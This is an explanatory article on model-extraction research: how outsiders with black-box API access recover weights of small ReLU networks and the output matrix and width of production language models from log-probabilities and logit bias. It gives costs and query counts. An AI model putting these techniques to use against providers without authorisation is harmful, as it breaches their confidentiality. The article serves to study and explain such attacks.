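# Black-box access to proprietary generative models and feature encoders: what outsiders can infer and learn

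## What a hosted model shows and what it hides

Most widely used AI models run on computers that their users do not own. A customer sends an input over the internet to the provider, the company or person running the model, and gets back an output. Programs send these requests and receive replies through an application programming interface (API). Under this arrangement, called black-box access, an outsider can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but cannot see its weights (the numbers set by training, billions of them in a large model), its code, or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). The provider usually also withholds the details of the design and the training data.

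A hosted model's outputs depend on its weights, so they carry some information about the weights. How much an outsider can learn depends on what the provider sends back besides the answer.

### One request to a language model

OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* includes a sample request that names a model, sets how much effort it should spend, and contains a question about the capital of France. The reply contains some identifiers, a short summary of the model's reasoning, an empty list where token probabilities could go, and the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The API hides the reasoning itself but reports its length. In another sample reply from the guide, the customer pays for 1,186 output tokens but can read only 162, because the other 1,024 were reasoning.

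A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit that a language model reads and writes, and the set of all its tokens is its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 of them. The model writes one token at a time. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, put the computation for a single token into one line:

$$f(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g(p))$$

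Here $p$ is the text so far, as a sequence of tokens. The function $g$ is nearly the whole model, and it turns $p$ into one internal vector of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the hidden dimension, or width. The output matrix $W$ has $h$ columns and a row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying $W$ by the internal vector gives each token a raw score, its logit. The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. For example, the first Llama models, whose weights Meta released, have widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

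Softmax then turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text.

Some APIs let the user change the token probabilities. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax. At temperature 2 the three probabilities flatten to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and at 0.5 they sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Logit bias adds a number to the logits of chosen tokens. A bias of 1 on the second token makes it as likely as the first, at 0.47 each.

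Many APIs that report probabilities give their logarithms, called log-probabilities. At temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits (1 for the first two tokens in the example). An outsider can't recover the logits' overall level from log-probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

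### One request to a feature encoder

A feature encoder takes an input such as a text or an image and returns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input's content. The request contains just the encoder's name and the input. A typical text encoder splits the text into tokens, computes an internal vector for each, and merges these into one, often by averaging them. The encoder is trained so that inputs with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. Customers pay for this property, which lets a search engine, for example, embed a million documents in advance, embed each query as it arrives, and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

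An encoder has no sampling step, and its output is far richer than text. A token sampled from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information. An embedding of a thousand numbers, at the usual 32 bits each, takes up 32,000 bits and comes straight from the model's last layers. But many encoders sit inside another product, such as a search tool or an image generator, where outsiders see only what that product does with the embedding.

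### The channels, and who offers them

The table lists the channels an outsider may be able to observe, with what OpenAI's and Google's documentation from 2026 offers on each.

| Channel | What the outsider gets | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The words of the reply, usually with a token count | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probability of the chosen token | One number per token of output | On some models, with reasoning switched off | On the Vertex AI cloud service; absent from the newer Interactions API |
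| Log-probabilities of several top tokens | The likeliest alternatives at each step | Up to 20, under the same condition | As for the chosen token |
| Logit bias | Control over the odds of chosen tokens | On some models | No such setting |
| Embeddings | A list of numbers per input | From separate embedding models | From separate embedding models |
| Images | A generated picture | Yes | Yes |
| Response time | The delay before and between pieces of the reply | Always observable | Always observable |

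The entries for OpenAI depend on the model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main text interfaces, still lists log-probabilities for up to 20 top tokens and a logit bias between −100 and 100, with the warning that support differs between models. For its newest models, OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove the temperature and log-probability settings unless reasoning effort is set to "none". Smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI explains in a help article how to use logit bias on "supported" models but does not list them. Reasoning models probably are not among them, since Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, listed logit bias in 2025 among the settings that those models lacked.

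Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini models on Vertex AI, and its *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* recommends them to developers for tasks such as judging how confident a classification is. Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig* includes settings for the log-probabilities of the chosen token and of its top alternatives. Google's *GenerationConfig* for the newer Interactions API lists neither. The latest Gemini models also ignore the temperature setting, according to sample code from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. For embeddings, an index of Google's documentation reproduced in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* (2026) lists gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2.

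Anthropic has exposed the least of the three. According to its 2025 documentation, its main API returned text and token counts but had no option for log-probabilities or logit bias, and Anthropic referred customers who wanted embeddings to another company, Voyage AI.

Providers restricted their APIs after researchers showed in 2024 what information the less restricted versions revealed. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers expose one log-probability per token and no logit bias. But OpenAI's smaller models and Vertex AI still return log-probabilities for several top tokens, and GPT-6 Astra returns none. So a method that needs even a single log-probability may work on a provider's cheaper models and fail on its best one.

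An outsider who sees only text can still estimate a token's probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the token appears. In a thousand replies, a token with a true probability of 0.25 will turn up in about 250, give or take 14. Rare tokens make this expensive, since seeing a one-in-a-million token takes around a million tries. Hidden reasoning also complicates the estimate, because the model generates new reasoning for each reply, and the probabilities of the visible words depend on that reasoning, which outsiders can't read.

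### From black box to white box

A white box, the opposite of a black box, is a model whose weights the outsider has. Open-weight models are white boxes because anyone can download them, and researchers use them to check whether the results of black-box methods are correct.

Black-box access comes in several levels. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks them for classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. From least to most informative, a reply may contain only the winning label, the label with its score, the top few scores, all the scores, or all the raw logits. Language-model APIs don't return all the logits, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that did.

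The next level is often called grey-box access. An outsider might obtain a few of the internal activations, or gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each part of the input. Physical access helps too. Jagielski and colleagues describe a team that recovered a network's weights by monitoring the power a chip drew while running it. Background knowledge is useful at every level of access. Someone who knows that a provider built its product on a particular open-weight model already knows most of what they want to find out before sending any requests.

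### The first extraction attacks

The study of how much a prediction service reveals took its present form with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller firm, BigML, had begun to let customers upload data, train a model on it and, in some cases, charge others for its predictions. Tramèr and colleagues called rebuilding a model from its answers "model extraction", and showed that for simple models it took little more than school algebra.

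Take logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from $d$ input numbers. The model gives "yes" the probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

where $x$ is the input and the unknowns are the $d$ weights in $w$ and the constant $\beta$. Rearranged, this becomes

$$\log \frac{P}{1 - P} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The outsider picks $x$ and reads $P$ from the reply, so each query yields one linear equation in $d + 1$ unknowns. Then $d + 1$ random queries will almost surely determine all of them.

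The team extracted copies of models that they had trained in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, using between 650 and 4,013 queries. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, the largest of these attacks would have cost two dollars. The obvious defence, returning only the label without the probability, gave limited protection. For several kinds of model, the team still matched the target on more than 99% of inputs, though this took up to 100 times as many queries.

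These were small models with a known form, and the services returned probabilities to many decimal places. Neither is true of modern language models, so the later literature splits into lines of work with different aims.

### Parameters, properties and behaviour

Outsiders cannot recover the exact weights of most neural networks from outputs alone, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes no output. Neither does reordering the units within a layer along with their weights. Recovering the parameters therefore means finding a set that differs from the original only by changes of this kind.

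A more modest aim is to estimate a single property, such as the width, the number of layers or the total number of parameters. An estimate can be off by a fifth and still be useful, because these figures are a good guide to what a model costs to run. But it doesn't give the outsider a working model that can answer questions.

The remaining aim is to copy only the model's behavior. The outsider collects the model's answers and trains another model on them, which is called distillation. This produces a surrogate model, whose weights need not resemble the original's.

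One can judge a copy by its fidelity, which means giving the same output as the original on every input, or by its accuracy, which means performing as well as the original on some task. When the original makes mistakes, a copy can match its accuracy without being faithful, because a faithful copy has to repeat those mistakes. For example, if a spam filter and its copy are each right about 95 of the same 100 emails but mislabel different ones, they disagree on 10 of the 100.

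Nobody can try every input, so experimenters report fidelity as the share of a chosen set of inputs on which the two models agree, and the result depends heavily on the set. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small classifier of clothing pictures, with the advantage of using the original's own training images. Agreement reached 93.4% on ordinary test pictures but only 60.2% on random noise. Using the same random starting point and order of training examples as the original raised agreement on the test pictures only to 93.7%. High accuracy was much easier to achieve. For a classifier of house-number photographs that was right 97.4% of the time, the team asked for just 250 labels, added a large stock of unlabelled photographs, and got a copy that was right 95.8% of the time.

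For a language model, "the same output" has to mean the same probabilities, since even the original model often answers the same prompt in different words.

Different outsiders need different things from a hosted model. A competitor who wants to avoid the cost of training will settle for an accurate copy, and would rather not inherit the original's mistakes. An attacker often wants a faithful copy, because an input designed to fool it has a better chance of fooling the original. Customers usually want to know whether the model answering them is the one they are paying for, and researchers often want a figure that the provider has declined to publish. Auditors perhaps have the hardest job, because they must make reliable claims about how a model behaves in general and, unless the law lets them demand more, they have only the replies that any customer could get.

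## Recovering every weight of a small network

Tramèr and colleagues could solve for the weights of a logistic regression because each reply gave them one linear equation. A similar idea works on networks of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias. It outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). As long as no unit switches on or off, the network computes a linear function of its input. When a unit switches, the slope of the output changes abruptly, by an amount that depends on that unit's weights. An outsider who can find the points where the slope changes and measure the slopes on either side can therefore calculate the weights.

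### One unit

Take a network with one input and one unit:

$$f(x) = 2 \cdot \max(0,\ 3x - 6) + 1$$

The outsider knows the form of the network but not its four numbers. Queries at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ both return 1, so the function is flat there. Queries at $x = 3$ and $x = 4$ return 7 and 13, so the slope there is 6. The line through the first two points is $y = 1$, the line through the other two is $y = 6x - 11$, and they meet at $x = 2$. A fifth query returns $f(2) = 1$, as predicted. If the function had other bends between $x = 1$ and $x = 3$, the prediction would almost certainly have failed. Jagielski and colleagues used this shortcut instead of a binary search, which needs more queries for every extra digit of precision.

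These five queries determine the function but not the four numbers. The slope of 6 is the product of the weight going into the unit, 3, and the weight coming out of it, 2. The formulas $1 \cdot \max(0, 6x - 12) + 1$ and $6 \cdot \max(0, x - 2) + 1$ give the same answers at every $x$. They differ only by the rescaling that no query can detect, so the outsider can pick either.

The sign of a unit's weights matters because a negative factor can't move through the max as a positive one can. The function $2 \cdot \max(0, 6 - 3x)$ has a slope of −6 to the left of 2, where its unit is active, and 0 to the right, so its slope also changes by +6. In this example the flat side shows which version is right, but in a network with a hundred units, the other units add their own slopes on both sides. The change of slope at a bend therefore gives a unit's weights up to scale, but doesn't show on which side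 of the bend the unit is active.

### One hidden layer

With several inputs, the outsider measures the change of slope along each of them. Suppose a unit has incoming weights 3 and −4 and an outgoing weight of 2. At its bend, the slope changes by 6 along the first input and by 8 along the second, so the sizes of the incoming weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. Moving along both inputs at once changes the slope by 2. The change would be 14 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs are opposite. The position of the bend then gives the bias, because the unit's weighted inputs and its bias add up to zero there.

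*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) examines the risk that arises when companies explain a model's decisions by publishing its gradients, which give the slopes along all inputs at once. Subtracting the gradients on either side of a bend gives all of a unit's incoming weights at once. The paper proves that an exact algorithm can recover a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units using on the order of $h \log h$ gradient queries, regardless of the number of inputs. Without gradients, the number of queries is multiplied by the number of inputs. In their experiments, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the gradients instead of using the exact algorithm to solve for the weights.

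Jagielski and colleagues then made the exact approach work on real networks, using outputs alone. Their networks had more inputs than hidden units, so they could choose inputs that changed one unit's value and kept the others fixed. To find the signs, they moved each unit up and down from zero and checked which direction changed the output, since the output changes only when the unit is on. On networks trained to read MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, they recovered 12,500 parameters with about 150,000 queries and 100,000 parameters with about 1.2 million. The smaller copies agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test images, and the largest disagreed on two.

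About one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong, but even these rare errors mattered because a wrong weight leads to a wrong bias, which affects every answer. For one network with 128 hidden units, agreement fell to 80%. The team raised it to 99.75% by keeping the extracted first-layer weights and training the rest. The same hybrid method reached 99.31% agreement on a network of 400,000 parameters.

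They also proved that some networks take too many queries to recover. A network with 30 hidden units can return zero on all but a tiny fraction of possible images, and finding that fraction takes on the order of $256^{10}$ queries, or about $10^{24}$. Trained networks are rarely this hard to recover, but units that hardly ever switch on or off also cause difficulty in practice.

### Deeper networks

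Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the attack to several hidden layers. They treated the weights like the secret key of a cipher, which an attacker tries to deduce by choosing inputs and studying how small changes pass through. Ciphers come out of decades of work on resisting such attacks, and neural networks don't. Their attack assumes that the outsider knows the number and width of the layers, can send any real numbers as input, and sees the raw output at 64-bit precision. It then goes layer by layer:

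1. Search along random lines through the input space for points where the slope changes. These bends come from units in every layer.
2. Calculate weights from each bend as if it came from the first layer. A first-layer unit switches along a single flat plane, so all its bends give the same answer. The boundary of a deeper unit changes direction wherever it crosses an earlier unit's, so its bends give answers that don't match. Keep the answers that repeat.
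3. Settle the sign of each unit in the layer.
4. Peel the layer off. Since the outsider can now compute its output for any input, the second layer takes the place of the first. Repeat from step 1.
5. Solve for the last layer, which has no ReLU, with ordinary linear equations.

From the second layer on, the outsider can control a unit's inputs only through the earlier layers. At a typical bend, about half of the previous layer's units are off, which hides the weights attached to them. The outsider therefore collects several bends of the same unit and joins the partial results where they overlap. Errors also grow quickly. An error of $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, enough to ruin the third, so the team added a step that doubles the number of correct digits before moving on to the next layer.

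Recovering the signs was the hardest step. In layers too wide for the outsider to control one unit at a time, the only general method was to try every combination of signs, and a layer of 256 units has $2^{256}$ combinations.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with a method whose running time grows only as a power of the number of units. At a bend, they nudge the input both ways along a direction that affects the chosen unit much more than the others. The nudge that changes the output more is usually the one that turns the unit on. Because some bends give the wrong answer, they take a majority vote over 200 of them. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small colour photographs, they found all the signs in about half an hour on 256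 processor cores.

That network had 1.25 million parameters, but the team started from the correct weights and recovered only the signs. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) ran both halves of the attack together and found that recovering the weights now took nearly all the time. Extracting an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters took 98 minutes. They also found that extra votes often didn't help with the difficult signs.

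*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) explains why the attack kept failing after the third layer. With so many units off, the equations often didn't determine the weights, and the attack then returned wrong ones. Bends from deeper layers also sometimes agreed with each other and were mistaken for bends of the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, the team carried out the whole extraction, from queries to finished copy, on networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each.

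The attack recovered 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 network's weights that affect the output. This is less impressive than it looks because about 98% of the weights in a network of that shape are in the first layer, which is easy to recover. The few missing weights affected roughly a quarter of all inputs, and on a network twice as wide, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

### How large a network

Perhaps the most unrealistic assumption in this work was that the outsider knows the architecture. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed it for fully connected networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. One of their two methods tries a width of one unit for a layer, then two, then three, and each time attempts to extract the next layer. Once the assumed width exceeds the true one, the outgoing weights of the surplus units come out as zero. In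 one of their networks, the test statistic fell by about seven orders of magnitude at that point, which made the true width easy to identify. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

| Attack | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Difference between copy and original |
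|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | Same label on 99.98% of test images |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 1 | 100,480 | 3 million | Output off by at most $4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 3 | 1,110 | 230,000 | Output off by at most $9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 | About 25,000 | 930 million | Output within 0.04% on 74% of inputs |
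| Shen and colleagues | 2 | About 55,000 | 8 to 14 million | Output off by at most $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Matching labels is a much weaker test than matching outputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov ran the older attack on a network of the same size as theirs and calculated that the copy's output could differ from the original's by as much as 34 somewhere in the input range.

The largest of these near-exact copies by parameter count still dates from 2020. Since then, researchers have mostly learned to copy deeper networks and to rely on fewer assumptions.

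### Seeing only the label

If a classifier returns only its top label, an outsider can't directly measure the slope of its outputs. But they can find the boundary where the label changes by taking two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halving the gap between them. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends wherever it crosses a place where a unit switches on or off. The outsider can then use the boundary's angles instead of the slopes to recover the weights.

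In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) recovered networks with up to 100,000 parameters from labels, within several hours on one processor core. But the number of queries doubles with every additional unit, so the attack works only on networks with few units, where most of the parameters come from the large number of inputs. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) presented an attack that avoids this exponential growth.

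Researchers disagree about whether the attack runs in polynomial time on deep networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that some units are on for almost every input, and that finding inputs where they switch gets exponentially harder with depth. According to *Normal Alignment* (2026), the evidence for each sign can also be so weak in deep layers that the attack gets many signs wrong, which again leads to exponential running time.

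A complete label-only attack now exists for small trained networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports extracting networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each, missing only units that were never or almost never active. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs.

### Why it doesn't work on production language models

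Carlini and colleagues, who used a different method to recover a single layer of some production language models, list several reasons why these attacks don't extend to a whole production model. One is that measuring a slope requires two inputs that differ by a tiny amount, which text can't provide because its tokens are discrete.

Language models also tend to use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which curve gently where a ReLU has a corner, so there is no exact bend to find. Researchers have started to work around this in transformers, the design behind most current language models. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) and *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) both deal with the feed-forward blocks, the part of a transformer that most resembles the networks above. But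 the first paper deals with isolated blocks, as its title says, and a customer of a text API can't feed numbers directly into one block and read its output.

In a complete transformer, the blocks alternate with attention layers, which let each token's vector draw on those of other tokens, and with normalisation steps, which rescale a vector according to its size. Attention multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input, and normalisation divides by another such quantity, so the output would curve even if every unit were a ReLU.

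Rounding is a problem even for the one-unit network. Suppose an API rounds its outputs to three decimals. Moving from $x = 3$ to $x = 3.0001$ raises the true output from 7 to 7.0006, but the API returns 7.001, so the outsider calculates a slope of 10 instead of 6. A larger step would fix this for the one-unit network, but in a large network it would cross the bends of other units.

Low precision inside the model hinders these attacks in a similar way. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules them out for its own 16-bit image networks partly for this reason. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) reduced the error by using all of a network's outputs at once, since each is another measurement of the same weights. However, the gain was clearest at 32 bits.

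Network size is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues used 930 million queries on a network of about 25,000 parameters, while the smallest of the first Llama models has 7 billion. At the 50 cents per thousand queries that Google charged in 2016, their queries would have cost about $470,000.

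## Recovering a language model's output matrix from token probabilities

The attacks on small networks work from the input towards the output, and they fail at the first step on a language model. In 2024 two teams started from the output instead. A language model's last operation before the softmax is a matrix multiplication, with no units that switch on and off, and customers see its result almost directly as token probabilities. Carlini and colleagues used this to recover the output matrices of two OpenAI models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had the same idea at about the same time and looked mostly at what customers could do with it.

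### Why the logits fill so few dimensions

From here on, let $h$ be the internal vector that goes into this last multiplication and $d$ its length, which is the model's width. The logits are then

$$z = Wh = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_d w_d$$

where $w_1$ to $w_d$ are the columns of the output matrix. Every prompt produces a mixture of the same $d$ columns, and only the proportions change. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each logit vector has 100,000 entries. But if the width is 4,096, all the logit vectors that the model can ever produce fit into 4,096 dimensions.

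Take a model with four tokens and a width of 2. An outsider sends three prompts and gets the logit vectors

$$(1, 0, 1, 2), \quad (0, 1, 1, -1), \quad (1, 2, 3, 0)$$

The third reply is the first plus twice the second, so it adds no new direction. Later replies won't add one either, however many prompts the outsider sends, so the outsider can infer that the width is $d = 2$. In every reply, the third logit is also the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. These two rules are specific to this model.

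The outsider can now write down an output matrix, with the first two replies as its columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On this reading, the internal vector for the third prompt was $(1, 2)$. But the columns $(1, 1, 2, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1, -1)$ work equally well if that vector was $(1, 1)$. In general, the outsider recovers $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible $d \times d$ matrix. Carlini and colleagues prove that for a standard transformer nobody can recover $W$ exactly from the outputs, because the earlier layers can compensate for some changes to $W$. An outsider could in principle narrow $G$ down to a rotation or reflection, which would roughly halve the number of unknowns, but the team knew of no efficient way.

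Real APIs return log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by a constant that changes with every prompt. Subtracting each vector's average from its entries removes the constant. The three vectors in the example become $(0, -1, 0, 1)$, $(-0.25, 0.75, 0.75, -1.25)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5, 1.5, -1.5)$, and the third is still the first plus twice the second. But the outsider can't distinguish $W$ from a matrix made by adding the same row of numbers to every row of $W$.

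### Finding the width in noisy data

Real outputs also contain rounding errors, so no reply is an exact mixture of earlier ones, and a simple count of independent vectors would keep rising. Both teams dealt with this by using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix $Q$ with the logit vectors as its columns into three factors:

$$Q = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions. $\Sigma$ holds a singular value for each direction, which measures how far the data extend along it, and $V^\top$ holds the proportions that rebuild each reply. In the four-token example, the singular values are about 4.1, 2.4 and 0. If an error changed the first entry of the third vector from 1 to 1.01, the last singular value would be about 0.004 instead of 0. The outsider therefore looks for the largest factor by which the singular values drop from one to the next. With this error,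 they drop by a factor of 1.7 and then by more than 600, so the width is 2.

The same decomposition yields the matrix. The outsider keeps the first $d$ columns of $U$ and multiplies each by its singular value, which gives $WG$.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open-weight models. One of them, Pythia 1.4B, has a width of 2,048. All the singular values were substantial until the team used more than 2,048 prompts, when a sharp drop appeared after the 2,047th value. This is one short of the true width because the model's normalisation step removes a dimension. The estimate was within 1 of the true width for five of the six models. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, the estimate was 757. The team found that this model uses only 757 of its dimensions, so the method measures the dimensions in use, which may be slightly fewer than the model's full width.

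To judge the recovered matrices, the team used the true $W$ to find the best-fitting $G$, then compared the recovered and true matrices weight by weight. The typical error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

### Rebuilding the logits from a few log-probabilities

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, so nearly all of the vocabulary was out of sight. Logit bias could bring it into view. Let $R$ be the likeliest token and $i$ any other. The outsider adds a bias $B$ to token $i$, large enough to lift it into the top five, and reads the log-probabilities of both tokens, $y_R$ and $y_i$. These differ by exactly as much as the two logits do after the bias, so $y_R - y_i = z_R - (z_i + B)$, and therefore

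$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

Suppose the logits are $(1, 0, 1, 2)$ and an API returns the log probabilities of the top two tokens. With token 4 as the reference and a bias of 5 on token 2, the API returns −0.08 for token 2 and −3.08 for token 4. The formula gives $-3.08 + 0.08 + 5 = 2$, which is the true difference between their logits.

When an API shows five tokens, one serves as the reference and each query gives the logits of the other four relative to it. A vocabulary of 100,000 therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Measuring the width $d$ takes far fewer queries than recovering the matrix, because the outsider needs the logits of only slightly more than $d$ tokens per prompt. If $d$ is 4,096, measuring it takes about 4 million queries, and recovering the whole matrix takes about 100 million.

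Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by giving one token a very large bias and four others a slightly smaller one. This made the model repeat the first token, and at each position the API revealed four more logits for a prompt one token longer. A simpler method worked until 2023, when OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens.

Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API gave slightly different probabilities when they repeated a query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. To tell which variant of the model each reply came from, they left the two most likely tokens without a bias. The difference between those tokens' log-probabilities stays the same whatever biases the other tokens receive, and it identifies the variant. Each query then gives three new logits instead of four, and the outsider has to sort the replies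 by variant. With four variants, a full set of logits for one prompt takes about 133,000 queries.

Carlini and colleagues also worked out what would happen if providers offered less. Suppose that an API shows only the top token's log-probability and lets users lower a token's logit by exactly 1. Lowering token $t$ frees some probability, and the top token gets a share of it. If the top token's log-probability moves from $y$ to $y'$, the probability of $t$ was

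$$p_t = \frac{e^{\,y - y'} - 1}{e^{-1} - 1}$$

For instance, if $t$ had a probability of 0.1, a top token at 0.5 would rise to about 0.534. The rise is tiny when $t$ is rare, which makes the estimate imprecise.

An outsider can recover logit differences from an API that accepts logit bias, even if it returns only text. The outsider raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token instead of its original top token. The bias at that point equals the difference between the two tokens' logits. Testing several tokens at once makes this search more efficient.

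| What the API offers | Queries per logit | Precision in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities, free choice of bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability, bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text only, free choice of bias, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Text only, free choice of bias, several tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

### What the method recovered from OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of the models it was serving on 1 January 2024. The costs in the table are what OpenAI charged, or would have charged, for the queries.

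| Model | Width | Cost of the width | Cost of the whole matrix | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |

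OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It had never published the first three, but agreed to their release because it was retiring those models. The team left out the figures for the two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's request, and deleted the data afterwards.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version of the model for less than $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They took this as an upper limit on the model's width, since every corrupted output adds a spurious dimension, and guessed that the true width was 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two. If so, about 500 of the outputs must have been corrupted.

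The guess is plausible but weak, because some models have widths that are not powers of two. The first Llama models include widths of 5,120 and 6,656, and babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. Inferring the model's size from its width is even less reliable. Finlayson and colleagues reasoned that models with a width of 4,096 usually have about 7 billion parameters, so gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. They added that the total could be much higher if the model used only some of its parameters for each token.

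These models are mostly of historical interest now. OpenAI gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and 23 October 2026 for the version Finlayson and colleagues measured.

### How little of the model this is

The largest of the first Llama models has an output matrix with 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns. That is about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. The share is larger in small models because the vocabulary doesn't shrink along with the rest of the model. In Pythia 70M, it exceeds a third.

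Unlike the attacks on ReLU networks, the method can't continue to the next layer, because it relies on the last step being linear. Carlini and colleagues say in their summary of the work that even a single non-linear step in between would break it. A thief also can't do much with the matrix alone, because the rest of the model is needed to produce the internal vectors.

The matrix has a few uses, such as finding tokens that can never be the single most likely choice. In the four-token example, token 1's logit is always the average of token 2's and token 4's, so token 1 can tie for first place but never hold it alone. Finlayson and colleagues point out that outsiders could search real models for such tokens, which might help them provoke odd behaviour.

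A more practical use is to obtain full outputs with fewer queries. In the example, the first two logits determine the other two. In a real model, once outsiders have the full logits for $d$ independent prompts, they need only $d$ logits from any new prompt to calculate the rest. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would reduce the queries needed for a full output from tens of thousands to about 800. Full outputs help people copy a model or recover a hidden prompt from the model's probabilities.

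### A signature in the outputs

The logit vectors that a model can produce form a subspace, and two models with different output matrices almost never share the same one. An outsider who knows the subspaces of several models can therefore tell which of them produced a given set of logits, without knowing the prompt. For example, the vector $(1, 1, 2, 0)$ can't come from the four-token model because its fourth logit would have to be 1. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on successive training snapshots of Pythia 70M. An output from one snapshot fitted that snapshot's subspace but not those of the snapshots just before and after.

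A customer who checks the subspace regularly can also learn what kind of change a provider has made:

| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same subspace | No update |
| Different logits, same subspace | The provider changed a hidden prompt, or retrained part of the model without touching the output matrix |
| Subspace changed in only a few dimensions | The provider used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a simple correction to the weights |
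| Entirely different subspace | The provider retrained the whole model, or replaced it |

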